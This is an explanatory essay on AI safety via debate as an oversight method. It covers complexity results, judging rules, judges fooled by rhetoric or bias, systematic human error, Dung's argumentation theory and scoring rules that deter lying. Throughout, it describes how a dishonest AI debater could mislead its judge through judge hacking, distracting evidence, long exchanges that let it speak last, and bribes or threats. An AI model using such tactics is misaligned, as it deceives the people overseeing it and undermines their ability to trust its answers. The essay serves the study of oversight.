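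Alice can win only if she starts by making *x* true. If she makes it false, Bob makes *y* true, and then the first part of the formula requires *z* to be true while the second requires it to be false. The order of the moves also matters. If Alice had to choose *z* before Bob chose *y*, Bob would win by copying her value, as he should, because the formula with that order is false.

This game follows an argument tree of the kind in Shah's proof. When Alice chooses a value, she supports her claim with a single subclaim, the same formula with that value filled in. A claim about every *y* has two subclaims, one for each value of *y*, and Bob picks the one he wants to dispute. The leaves are the formulas with every value filled in. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ ways to fill them in, and the judge checks only one of them.

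Debates of polynomial length can't settle anything outside PSPACE, because a program could play through every possible debate in turn, reusing the same memory.

Irving and colleagues offer all this as an analogy and don't expect practical learning algorithms to handle every problem in PSPACE. They infer from the theorem that the judge's ability need not be the bottleneck.

They also point out a problem with chance events. Suppose the debaters disagree about the outcome of a simulation that includes random noise at every step. A dishonest debater could choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely, and a judge who checks one step would find nothing wrong. The theorem holds again if the random numbers are fixed in advance as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues doubt that realistic debaters could learn to play the resulting game.

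### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read only a few bits of the debate. Limiting the judge to polynomial time doesn't guarantee this, because the judge might still have to read the whole debate. For example, a calculation might use 2²⁰ (about a million) logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to identify Bob's gate, then the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits.

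The same method works on the judge's own reasoning. Alice writes out, step by step, how the judge would process the whole debate, and Bob points to a mistake in her account. The number of bits the judge must read therefore grows only logarithmically with the question's length, for any problem that a debate of polynomial length can settle. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also treats human judgement as scarce, and looks for rules that solve many kinds of problem while rarely consulting it.

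Suppose a human judge has to evaluate an argument tree that is six levels deep, with ten subclaims under each claim. The tree has a million leaves, and spending a minute on each would take more than eight years of full-time work. In a debate, the judge sees only 60 claims, ten at each level. Bob disputes one of the ten at each level. The judge checks the last claim he disputes, and nobody checks the 54 claims he doesn't dispute.

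If exactly one of the million leaves were false, a judge who checked a leaf at random would miss it 999,999 times out of a million. But in the debate, Bob chose the route to the leaf and had every reason to head for a false one. If Bob is a strong debater, a true leaf is therefore good evidence that the others are true, as in the code dispute.

### Why the judge accepts undisputed claims

This reasoning works only if the judge treats the 54 undisputed claims as true. Irving and colleagues built a game that shows why this can be reasonable. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. Each debater may reveal one pixel in the whole debate. Alice says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. If the pixel there isn't green, Bob can reveal it and win. If he saves his pixel, he in effect admits she is right about the colour. One pixel can therefore back up any number of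 claims, as long as both debaters know what is in the picture.

The judge may even have to accept claims without understanding them. In an example from the same paper, Alice and Bob debate a proof that is thousands of pages long. Both accept three statements from category theory: that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see that its uniqueness follows from the three statements, and rules for Bob. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

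In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Demski (2020) doubted that any simple instruction to the judge would give the debaters the right incentives. He imagined people who can add only two numbers at a time and want an AI system to add up a long list. An honest debater would state the total, then the total of each half, and so on.

Suppose the judge just gives an honest opinion. Early in training, the judge has no reason to trust either debater. The judge can check only a few of the many sums in the transcript, which isn't enough to work out the total, so a debater gains little by breaking the sum down properly. Late in training, the first debater is nearly always right, so the judge believes it and discounts whatever the second one says. Even if the second debater catches a mistake in one of the smaller sums, the judge may decide that the mistake makes no difference to the answer.

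Demski then considered a rule from school debating, under which any statement, including a refutation, stands unless someone refutes it. He rejected it because it rewards whoever speaks last. He also tried making a debater lose as soon as it says something the judge can recognise as false, but that rewards saying very little. In his example, one debater says the total is 92 and refuses to explain. The other says it is 91, made up of 50 and 41, which gives its opponent more to attack. The judge can't confirm either total and sides with the first debater, who is usually right.

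Christiano replied with a rule that depends on how much of the debate is left:

- If no steps are left, the judge makes a best guess.
- If *N* + 1 steps are left and nobody has challenged anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended its statements in a debate with *N* steps.
- If the debaters disagree about a subclaim, the rest of the debate is about that subclaim, and the judge rules on it alone.

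For Demski's list, the rule extends from short debates to longer ones. The judge can add two numbers without help. With one step of debate, the list can have four numbers. The debater gives the sum of each pair. If either sum were false, the opponent would challenge it and win, because the judge can check a pair. So if nobody objects, the judge can accept both sums and add them. The judge can then trust unchallenged sums of four numbers in a debate about eight, and so on. Ten steps are enough for 2,048 numbers.

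Christiano said that a debater who justifies its answer beats one who neither justifies its own nor challenges that justification. A false justification might succeed for a while, until the opponent learns to attack it.

He also admitted that the assumption is wrong at the start of training. Even at the end, silence shows only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. He called what the judge can infer from this "basically the open research question". So the rule makes the presumption coherent, but the presumption is only as reliable as the opponent who stays silent.

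Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended the judge who gives an honest opinion. She suggested starting the system off on records of human debates to deal with the weak feedback early in training. She had also imagined debates in which one side must argue "yes" and the other "no". Demski agreed that this would greatly reduce his worries about an honest judge, since neither side would be more likely to be right just because it spoke first. But many hard questions don't have a plain yes or no answer, and often the most useful reply is that the question rests on a mistake.

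### What a depth limit rules out

Under Christiano's rule, a claim that needs more steps than the debate has left can only be guessed at. With ten steps, the judge can trust a total for 2,048 numbers, but a debate over 4,096 numbers ends while the debaters are still arguing about a group of four.

More subclaims at each level would help, but only up to a point. Suppose the question is the average of a billion measurements, and each step divides the disputed group into ten. After six steps, the disputed group still has 1,000 measurements, and the judge must either average them or accept an answer without checking it. *AI safety via debate* notes that even simple statistics require debates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

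The complexity classes show the same effect. Debates with a fixed number of statements can settle only the problems in one of the middle rows of the table above. They can settle all PSPACE problems only if they get longer as the questions do. Most computer scientists believe that each extra statement lets a debate settle new problems, though this too is unproved.

A judge may lose track of a long debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory the judge can still decide the debate, just as an amateur can check a game of Go by confirming that each move is legal and counting the final score. They suspect that people would make more mistakes when judging this way.

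If a question is too deep for the time available, the best outcome is for the debaters to admit it. Christiano said that when no steps are left, the judge shouldn't accept "*X*, because *Y* and *Z*" unless *Y*, *Z* and the inference are all self-evident. Any doubt about *Y* and *Z* carries over to *X*, so "I don't know, but I suspect *X*" is a better answer than "definitely *X*".

A debater may also have to prove that the question is too deep. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating who wins from a certain position in Go, and they have 100 moves. Alice says that this is too few to settle the question. They play on, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the question wasn't too deep. If he can't, Alice has justified her claim that 100 moves are too few.

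The judge has to reward pleas of ignorance, but not so readily that the debaters learn to say that nobody can know anything. A developer would notice if they always said this, but would find it much harder to spot a single question on which Alice should have admitted ignorance and Bob had no way of showing that she should have.

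## Judges who can be fooled, and the assumption that every bad argument can be rebutted

Shah's proof needs a judge who never approves a false step. The 2018 model has such a judge, a program with limited time that may fail to settle a question but never gets a check wrong. Human judges do get checks wrong, and a debater trained to win will look for those mistakes.

### A judge with failure states

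*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* keeps the time limit but gives the judge failure states, in which the judge approves something without checking it properly. Demski's example is a travelling salesman who asks an AI system for a short route through a list of cities. The judge can add up the distances, but whenever the system uses a word like "democratic" or "peaceful", the judge approves the route without doing the sum. Demski admits this is a little absurd, but says experiments have found similar effects.

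Suppose the salesman will accept any route under 5,000 km. If the judge always added up the distances, one statement from one debater would be enough, because short routes would pass and long ones would fail. With Demski's judge, a debater can propose a "peaceful" route of 5,600 km and win. The opponent's reply, "add up the distances", contains nothing the judge couldn't have worked out alone, but it is meant to get the judge out of the failure state. Demski assumes that people correct their errors once someone explains them well enough, so the reply works.

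There is some evidence for the failure states. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used language models to write 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of them, one side argued in one of four styles meant to exploit a bias, such as trust in jargon or in long answers. That side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the manipulative styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single style had a statistically significant effect on its own.

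If honest debaters would otherwise win 70% of the time, they would still win most debates after losing 8.6 points. But a debater in training could keep searching for better tricks, a problem that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* calls judge hacking. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one of six language models, so a typical rhetorical trick may have a smaller effect. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so nobody pointed the trick out to the judge, and the experiment doesn't test Demski's assumption that people recover.

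Giving people access to the facts may not be enough to keep them from being fooled. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked freelancers to assess a language model's answers to questions in law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The participants could research each answer online, but they became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. No opponent argued against the answers, so the study doesn't show whether a debater who pointed out the errors would have helped.

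### Defeaters for proposals and for arguments

Demski builds on a hypothesis from Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher. Armstrong was concerned with what happens when a powerful system searches for the option that people will rate most highly. Even if the system has a perfect model of a human evaluator, the winning option may be terrible, because evaluators make mistakes and the search favours options that benefit from them. Armstrong's "no indescribable hellworld" hypothesis is that for any terrible option, some explanation would show a human why it is terrible. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater, and he extends the idea from options to arguments. His case for debate rests on four premises:

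1. Every sufficiently bad proposal has a sound defeater.
2. Every bad argument has one too.
3. Defeaters are themselves arguments, so an unsound defeater also has a sound defeater, and so on at every level.
4. A sound argument never has a sound defeater, though it may have unsound ones.

The first premise would be of little use without the second. A system trained only to attack proposals would learn to produce clever arguments against almost anything, and the developer has no list of genuine defeaters to check them against.

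In Demski's example, someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. One debater suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. The first replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten in that case. The objection sounds decisive until the first debater mentions Sally, so it is an unsound defeater with a sound defeater of its own.

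Demski supports the hypothesis by asking what it would mean for an outcome to violate our values if nobody could ever explain to us how. He thinks the same reasoning applies to bad arguments, though he says Armstrong's hypothesis isn't clearly true or false. The reasoning shows at most that an explanation exists, and that explanation may be very long or too hard for any debater to find.

A commenter pointed out that the debate must also be about the right question. If the developer asks how much a policy would raise some economic measure, the honest answer may be "a lot", even if the policy would be a disaster in other ways. There is an explanation of why it would be a disaster, but it doesn't answer the developer's question.

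### Why Demski expects NP and not PSPACE

In the 2018 model, one statement lets the judge solve any problem in NP, and more statements extend this up to PSPACE. Demski's judge can't solve every NP problem with one statement, because the statement may be a long route whose pleasing name fools the judge. Later rounds are meant to correct such errors. If they succeed, the judge can do what the 2018 judge could do after one statement, which is to recognise a correct answer when shown a short proof of it. Demski suggested that error correction uses up the extra power that would otherwise let the judge solve problems beyond NP, up to PSPACE.

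Demski also doubts that a judge with honest opinions would believe the claims that PSPACE problems require, such as a count of the primes below 1,024, where it takes ten rounds to expose a false total. In the comments on his essay, he distinguishes statements that no honest reply would immediately defeat from statements that would survive a debate of any length. Suppose the judge trusts the debaters to avoid lies that one good reply would expose, but no others. This judge can accept an unchallenged route, because one reply could have pointed out a wrong distance, but has no reason to accept an unchallenged count of primes.

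Another commenter objected that this makes debate uncompetitive, because a judge who can't trust claims further down the tree needs a huge number of debates to check an answer with a huge tree. Demski replied that he was claiming only to handle questions whose answers have short explanations. To go beyond those, he suggested working in stages, much as iterated amplification does. The developer trains debaters until the judge can trust them on short explanations, then freezes that version and lets the judge consult it. The judge can then check more, so a new round of training can cover harder questions, and the process repeats. Demski said he had no training procedure that would secure even the first stage.

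He didn't rule out PSPACE. The 2018 argument might also apply if training did reach the honest equilibrium, but he wanted a case for debate that would hold even if training didn't reach it.

### Does the assumption imply weak factored cognition?

Demski meant his premises as an alternative to factored cognition. Shah replied that they imply it. If debaters can find a defeater whenever one exists, he argued, we can turn the chain of replies into an argument tree. For the kitten, his construction gives:

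- You should buy a kitten.
  - The best defeater of this proposal is that you may have to move.
  - If that objection stands, it defeats the proposal.
  - The objection doesn't stand.
    - Its best defeater is that Sally would take the kitten.
    - If that reply stands, it defeats the objection.
    - The reply stands.
      - It has no defeater.

The judge can check whether one remark would defeat another. But claims about the *best* defeater, including the claim that there is none, depend on a search through everything a debater could have said. Demski objected to these leaves because they are true only under optimal play, which no human can verify. Shah therefore wrote an amended "special-tree" hypothesis that makes an exception for them. In this version, each claim above the leaves has exactly one leaf directly below it that names a best defeater, and the judge accepts that leaf automatically.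 The conditions of the weak form still apply to the rest of the tree.

Shah then claimed that Demski's premises imply the special-tree version, and that this version together with optimal play gives an honest equilibrium. Demski accepted that the automatic leaves make some sense, because a judge with access to a perfectly trained debate system could ask it for the best defeater. But the special-tree version then assumes that training has succeeded, so it can't be used to determine whether training will work.

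Demski objected mainly to the claim that his premises imply the special-tree version. The premises imply that bad arguments have defeaters, but not that correct answers have good arguments. If a debater gives a correct answer that nobody can support, as with Plato's lunch, the opponent can reply that the debater has offered no reason to believe it. That reply is sound and has no defeater, so Shah's construction fails at the first step. Demski's other counterexample was a PSPACE problem. He was willing to suppose that HCH could solve one, but a debater might still have no argument that would convince a fallible judge.

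The two men also used "dishonest" differently. Demski meant an argument that looks valid on first reading but is bad in some way. If we instead call an argument dishonest whenever it lacks a checkable tree, his second premise becomes the claim that one reply can expose any flaw in any tree. He thought this was implausibly strong and compared it to assuming that PSPACE equals NP.

Shah conceded that, contrary to his earlier claim, the premises don't imply weak factored cognition, and that his first claim about special trees was probably false under Demski's model. Demski conceded that the unusual scoring rule in his essay helps only under strange assumptions. They agreed that the central dispute had little to do with factored cognition.

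Shah also noticed a missing premise, that at least some sound arguments have no defeater, not even an unsound one that the judge finds convincing. Otherwise, the debate gives no sign of which side is honest. Demski wasn't confident about assuming this. He thought it safer to suppose that some possible string of words would talk a human out of anything. He hoped instead that sound defeaters would be easier to find during training, and said that spelling this out had somewhat lowered his confidence in debate.

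### A judge who reasons well but runs out of patience

A judge who isn't swayed by rhetoric may still reach the wrong verdict. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simple game called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a number that depends on them. In each of *N* rounds, both debaters reveal one feature. Lying is pointless because the judge can look up any one feature. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, except that it ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate does better.

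If the answer depends on at most *N* features, optimal debaters give the true answer, since either of them can reveal all the relevant features alone. If it depends on *N* + 1 features, the error can be as large as the scale allows. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble:

- **Unfair questions.** Suppose the question is whether a hundred features all equal 1, and they do. The honest debater has to reveal all hundred, while the opponent only has to avoid helping.
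- **Unstable questions.** Suppose the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, a single hidden feature leaves the judge at 50%. If the judge expects 1s to be rare, each new 1 makes the judge confidently switch sides.
- **Distracting evidence.** A dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem with the honest answer. An equally unlikely fact resolves it, but the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing that fact.

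Some of these failures arise because debaters can't make general claims. If Alice could claim that all hundred features equal 1, Bob would have to name a feature that equals 0, and the judge would need to check only that one. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to the success of debate, but their model leaves them out.

In one special case, the features are independent pieces of evidence for or against a single claim. If the judge measures belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability for to the probability against, she can simply add up the evidence. Suppose she starts undecided, and the evidence for the claim is one item worth 2 and four worth 1, while the evidence against it is one item worth 3 and one worth 2. The full total is 6 − 5 = 1, a probability of about 73%. In a debate of two rounds, each side shows its two strongest items, and the total is 3 −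 5 = −2, or about 12%. Both sides told the truth and the judge added correctly, but the true answer lost because its support was spread over many small points.

Debate does better when a few features matter most. Suppose the first feature can change the answer by at most a half, the second by a quarter, the third by an eighth, and so on, and each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature. Kovařík and Carey prove that after 1 + 2 + … + *n* rounds, the error is at most (*n* + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹. With *n* = 10, the error is below 0.6% after 55 rounds, although the judge hasn't seen any feature in full.

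They also propose a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If swapping the debaters' speaking order has a large effect on who wins, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth.

Kovařík and Carey left biased judges to future work but suggested modelling them as starting with the wrong probabilities. In the additive example, a judge who starts 3 units too high finishes 3 units too high, because nothing in the debate addresses the starting point. They also mentioned bribes and threats, which would work on a judge who believed them even if the debater could not carry them out.

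### Errors in unknown places

Polling several judges can correct for random mistakes. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of eleven is wrong only about 1% of the time. But polling doesn't help if all eleven share a bias. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposed a change to the rules for that case.

Elsewhere, Irving notes that if people are systematically biased, even having a human judge every leaf of the argument tree may give unsafe results, whatever the rules of the debate. His example is using oversight methods to check safety research done by AI systems, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

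His proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may choose a set of up to a fraction ε of all questions, and whenever a human is asked one of them, he can change the answer to any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any such set.

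For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob can overturn ten answers. If Alice's case needs all fifty of its human judgements to be right, Bob can win by overturning one. If she has eleven separate lines of support, each sufficient alone and resting on different questions, Bob can break only ten of them. The rule rewards arguments that don't depend on any small group of judgements.

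The difficulty is that ε depends on which questions it is measured over. People may be wrong on only 0.1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might steer towards strange questions, nearly all of which fall within that 0.1%. Irving says we can observe which questions trained debaters raise, though we would still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly. We also may not know the distribution of questions that people normally meet.

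Bob's set is also far too large to write down. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever a question reaches a human, Cliff decides whether it belongs to the set. The developer resets Cliff each time to keep the decisions consistent, and tests Cliff on random questions to check that the set isn't too large. But Cliff has to work out in advance which answers will be worth overturning, and that could be very hard. Irving was also unsure how much of the result would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

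If a few wrong human judgements wouldn't change the result, the second debater may not be needed. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proves this for computations whose result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. A single AI system performs the computation and reports what a human would say to each question. To change the result, it must misreport more than a fraction ε of the answers, so the judge can catch it by checking a random sample. With ε at 1%, a sample of 500 would include at least one false report more than 99% of the time. The full protocols also have to establish that the system asked the right questions, which is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues consider this robustness natural, because a result that depends on every human answer being right isn't worth much.

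Wei Dai questioned how many answers are robust in this sense. In his analogy, the human is an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. Alice wants to show that one program stops, but she can't prove it herself. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob can overturn the oracle's answer to every one of them, and Alice loses even though she is right. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was. But if the evidence for each answer to important questions about AI systems also comes from a narrow set of judgements, Irving's rule would reject many correct answers.

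Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε when there are no correct answers to compare people's judgements with. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers, which would give a rough estimate of ε if we knew the distribution of questions. Otherwise, a developer could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this wasn't an amazing option. It sets ε by how cautious the system can be while still making progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

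## When the last speaker wins, and which scoring rules prevent it

Shah's missing premise was that some sound arguments have no convincing false reply. If every sound argument has one, two debaters can keep answering each other for as long as the rules allow, and the judge sides with whoever speaks last. Demski had designed an unusual scoring rule to deal with this, and he and Shah argued about it in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*.

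### A debate as a chain of replies

Alice opens a debate with argument *A*₀, Bob answers with *A*₁, and each later reply (*A*₂, *A*₃ and so on) defeats the one before it. In the kitten debate, *A*₀ is the advice to buy a kitten, *A*₁ is the warning about moving, and *A*₂ is the reply about Sally.

If the chain ends at *A*ₙ, nothing defeats *A*ₙ, so it stands. It defeats *A*ₙ₋₁, so *A*ₙ₋₂ stands, and so on back to the start. The opening argument stands if *n* is even and falls if *n* is odd. Since Alice makes all the even-numbered arguments, the last speaker wins.

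This is harmless if the last speaker won because no reply was left, as with Sally and the kitten, but it is a problem if the debate ran out of time. A commenter on Demski's essay imagined speeches that keep doubling in length. Alice takes ten minutes to argue for doing *X*, Bob takes twenty to explain why she is wrong, Alice takes forty to answer, and Bob takes eighty. In each reply, the speaker concedes that the previous speech is right in most cases, describes an exception, and explains why that speech sounded convincing anyway. A judge with four hours hears four speeches, which take 150 minutes, and rules for Bob. A judge with eight hours also hears the fifth, for a total of 310 minutes, and rules for Alice.

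Shah distinguished three cases:

- If every chain of replies ends within the debate, the honest debater always gets the last word, because the debate reaches a point where no false reply is left. Honesty is then the only equilibrium.
- If no chain ever ends, a liar never runs out of replies. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but so is dishonesty, and the last speaker wins.
- If most chains end quickly but some go on forever, honesty usually pays, but a debater can sometimes do just as well by lying.

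As in Shah's proof, these claims are about the debater who speaks first, or about two debaters who answer at the same time.

Demski had assumed that debaters who answer simultaneously would try to choose different answers, because neither can win if they agree. He then saw that if the worse answer always loses, both will give the better answer and settle for a draw. But he wasn't convinced that the worse answer always loses, because its defender can attack the better answer, start a long exchange and hope to speak last. Demski put the chance of success at 50%, so a debater with the worse answer would do better to try this than to accept a certain loss.

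That figure is about right if the debate stops at random. Suppose it stops after each statement with probability *p*. The debater who has just spoken gets the last word if the debate stops now, or after two more statements, or after four, and so on. The probability that they get the last word is therefore *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)⁴ + …, which equals 1/(2 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1, this is about 53%.

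### Dung's theorem

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a theory in 1995 that makes these cases exact. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to give a scientific account of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. His theory ignores what the arguments say and keeps track only of which argument attacks which. A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A set is *complete* if it meets two conditions:

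1. No argument in the set attacks another argument in the set, or itself.
2. The set contains every argument it defends, and no others.

A complete set is a position that a reasonable person could hold. It is consistent, and it includes everything the person can defend and nothing else.

Dung calls a collection of arguments well-founded if it has no endless sequence in which each argument attacks the one before. He proves that a well-founded collection has exactly one complete set. We can find this set by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, then repeatedly adding every argument the current set defends until there are none left to add. Every complete set contains the result, *G*, so we only need to show that none is larger.

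In a well-founded collection of arguments, *G* attacks every argument outside *G*, so nobody can add one to *G* without contradiction. Suppose instead that *G* neither contained nor attacked some argument *A*. *G* contains every argument it defends, so it can't defend *A*. This means some argument *B* attacks *A* and *G* doesn't attack *B*. *G* can't contain *B* either, because then it would attack *A*. So *B* is in the same position as *A*, and some *C* in that position must attack *B*, and so on. The result would be an endless chain of attacks, which a well-founded collection can't have.

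Now take an endless chain of replies, in which each *A*ᵢ₊₁ attacks *A*ᵢ and there are no other attacks. Every argument has an attacker, so the construction has no argument to start from, and *G* is empty. The empty set is complete, and so are the set of even-numbered arguments and the set of odd-numbered ones. *A*₂ defends *A*₀, *A*₄ defends *A*₂, and so on, and the odd-numbered arguments defend each other in the same way. The judge can therefore side with Alice, Bob or neither without inconsistency.

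If we cut the chain at *A*ₙ, the theorem applies again. The only complete set is the even-numbered arguments if *n* is even and the odd-numbered arguments if *n* is odd. Cutting at *A*₁₀₀ supports Alice and cutting at *A*₁₀₁ supports Bob, so a longer debate brings the judge no closer to the truth.

Every real transcript is finite, and *Basic properties of Dung’s extensions* gives finite collections of arguments without loops as the simplest example of well-founded ones. A judge can therefore always work out a single verdict from a chain of replies. But that verdict is reliable only if the chain would also have ended with more time, so the theorem has to apply to everything the debaters could have said as well as to what they did say.

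Dung's condition is sufficient for a single verdict, but it isn't necessary. In his opening example, two people from countries at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the other's government for not recognising his. The second answers that the first man's government doesn't recognise his either. These two arguments attack each other in an endless loop. The first speaker then says that the other government is terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. Nothing in the example attacks this argument, so there is exactly one complete set, and it contains both of the first speaker's arguments.

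An endless exchange therefore does no damage if one side also has a reply that nobody can answer. Dung's theory doesn't take into account whether that reply is true, so the honest debater needs to be the one who has it. In Shah's third case, the dangerous questions are those on which a liar has a convincing answer to every honest reply.

### What the last word is worth

Kovařík and Carey calculated how much a debater gains from arguing second in their model of debate about features of the world. Suppose the judge's final estimate is *L* when the debater who wants a low number argues second, and *H* when the debater who wants a high number does. Whoever argues second can react to everything the other has said, so *L* is never greater than *H*. Every answer between *L* and *H* is optimal for a debater who doesn't know who will argue second. If the debaters choose different answers in that range,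 the one who argues second can expect to gain the difference between the two answers.

The gap also limits how accurate the debate can be. If *L* is 0.3 and *H* is 0.7, optimal debaters may give either answer, and at least one of the two is wrong by 0.2 or more wherever the truth lies. If the judge sides completely with whoever spoke last, *L* is 0 and *H* is 1, so at least one answer is wrong by 0.5 or more. That is why Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the speaking order as a test. Choosing the order at random makes the game fair to the debaters but doesn't reduce the error.

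A debate can pass this test and still reach the wrong verdict. In the earlier example of evidence spread over many small points, the true answer lost whoever spoke first. People may also give too much weight to whatever they hear first, which Kovařík and Carey mention could favour the first speaker in some real debates.

Even a perfect rule against repetition would stop only the endless exchanges that loop. It wouldn't stop the doubling speeches, since each one adds something new. A program also couldn't enforce the rule alone. Kovařík and Carey note that a program can forbid repeated sentences, but a human has to notice when a debater rephrases an old point.

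### Three ways to score a reply

In *AI safety via debate*, the judge gives a single verdict after the last statement. Demski objected that this leaves a losing debater no reason to stop lying, because even a slim chance of winning is better than none. He wanted the judge to score every reply and add up the points, so that a debater could lose points for each new lie, however far behind they already were.

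Under Demski's rule, the judge assesses each reply on the assumption that nobody will defeat it. If a reply appears to defeat the previous argument, its speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A speaker who concedes or replies unconvincingly gains nothing. The debate may stop at random after any statement, and otherwise ends when nobody has more to say.

Suppose Bob has run out of honest replies. He can concede, or he can tell a convincing lie that Alice will refute unless the debate stops first, which happens with probability *p*. His gain from lying instead of conceding depends on the scoring rule:

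- With one verdict at the end, worth 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, Bob wins only if the debate stops after his lie. His expected gain is *p*.
- With plus 1 for defeating an argument and minus 1 for having one defeated, Bob earns a point at once and loses it if Alice refutes him. His expected gain is 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*.
- With plus 1 and minus 2, his expected gain is 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

The last column of the table shows what happens if Bob tells a new lie after every refutation.

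| Scoring rule | Gain from one lie | With *p* = 0.1 | Lying after every refutation, with *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict at the end | *p* | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Plus 1, minus 1 | *p* | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Plus 1, minus 2 | 2*p* − 1 | −0.8 | −4.2 |

The first two rules give the same results because both reward the last speaker. The second rule scores every reply, but each refutation cancels the point before it, so only the last reply counts.

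Demski rejected the second rule for this reason. Even if the debate never stopped early, Bob would face no penalty for a lie that Alice always refutes. If one debater in an otherwise honest group lied only when the alternative was to concede, training would not correct the lying, and would reinforce it if opponents sometimes failed to refute the lies.

Under the third rule, a lie that the opponent is sure to refute raises the liar's expected score only if the debate is more likely than not to stop before the refutation. Penalties other than 2 can also deter lying. With a penalty of *k*, one lie changes the expected score by 1 − *k*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *k* is greater than 1/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1, any penalty above about 1.11 is enough.

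Demski also saw an advantage for training. Each statement's score depends only on the judge's reaction and the next reply, so a developer could train the system to respond honestly at each point, without the system having to plan how to reach a winning position. Shah didn't see why the payoffs had to change. He thought that a verdict at the end already made honesty the best strategy under Demski's own assumptions, and that the new rule seemed to add dishonest equilibria without solving anything.

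### Conceding to a liar

The penalty applies to honest replies too. Suppose Alice opens with a false answer, and Bob has a sound defeater that will convince the judge. Let *r* be the probability that Alice answers the defeater with a convincing lie before the debate stops. Bob's expected score is 1 − 2*r* if he replies and 0 if he concedes, so he replies only if *r* is below one half. If Alice always has another lie ready and *p* = 0.1, then *r* is 0.9, and Bob's expected score for an honest reply is −0.8, the same as for a lie in the table.

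Shah pointed out that the first debater could therefore lie and the second would keep quiet. He considered this worse than zero-sum rules, which at least give the honest debater a reason to object. Demski agreed that it was "really bad" and that keeping the chance of a convincing false reply below 50% in every case was a demanding requirement.

In his essay, Demski estimated that a reply is worth about *s* − 2*r* if it has probability *s* of convincing the judge and probability *r* of provoking a successful lie. Suppose Bob's honest refutation has an 80% chance of convincing the judge and a 30% chance of provoking a successful lie. It is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so Bob speaks. If the chance of provoking a successful lie rises to 45%, the refutation is worth −0.1 and he concedes.

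A debater who wants to attack a true statement faces the same calculation with the difficulties reversed. If the false attack has a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of provoking a successful honest reply, its expected score is 0.3 − 1.4 = −1.1. Demski thought this favoured honesty overall, as long as judges can tell truth from lies with some reliability. But some lies are easier to argue than others, so the argument covers every case only if even the easiest lie is more than twice as hard to argue convincingly as the hardest true refutation.

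A smaller penalty would make Bob more willing to reply. With *k* = 1.2, he makes a convincing honest reply if the chance of a successful lie in return is below 1/1.2, or about 83%. If the opponent refutes lies 90% of the time, lying still loses points on average, but only slightly (1 − 1.2 × 0.9 = −0.08). In general, the penalty deters false replies without deterring honest ones only if debaters successfully answer false replies more than 1/*k* of the time and honest replies less than 1/*k* of the time. If liars can answer the truth as easily as honest debaters can answer lies, no value of *k* works.

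The result may then depend on which debater is bolder. Suppose every argument has a convincing defeater, *p* is 0.1, and Alice always replies while Bob always concedes. Alice can't do better, because she gets her points without risk. Bob can't do better either, because any reply would be worth −0.8 to him. This is true whether or not Alice is honest. Demski compared his game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain a little by hurting the other more, but his debaters take turns and can resign at any time to limit their losses.

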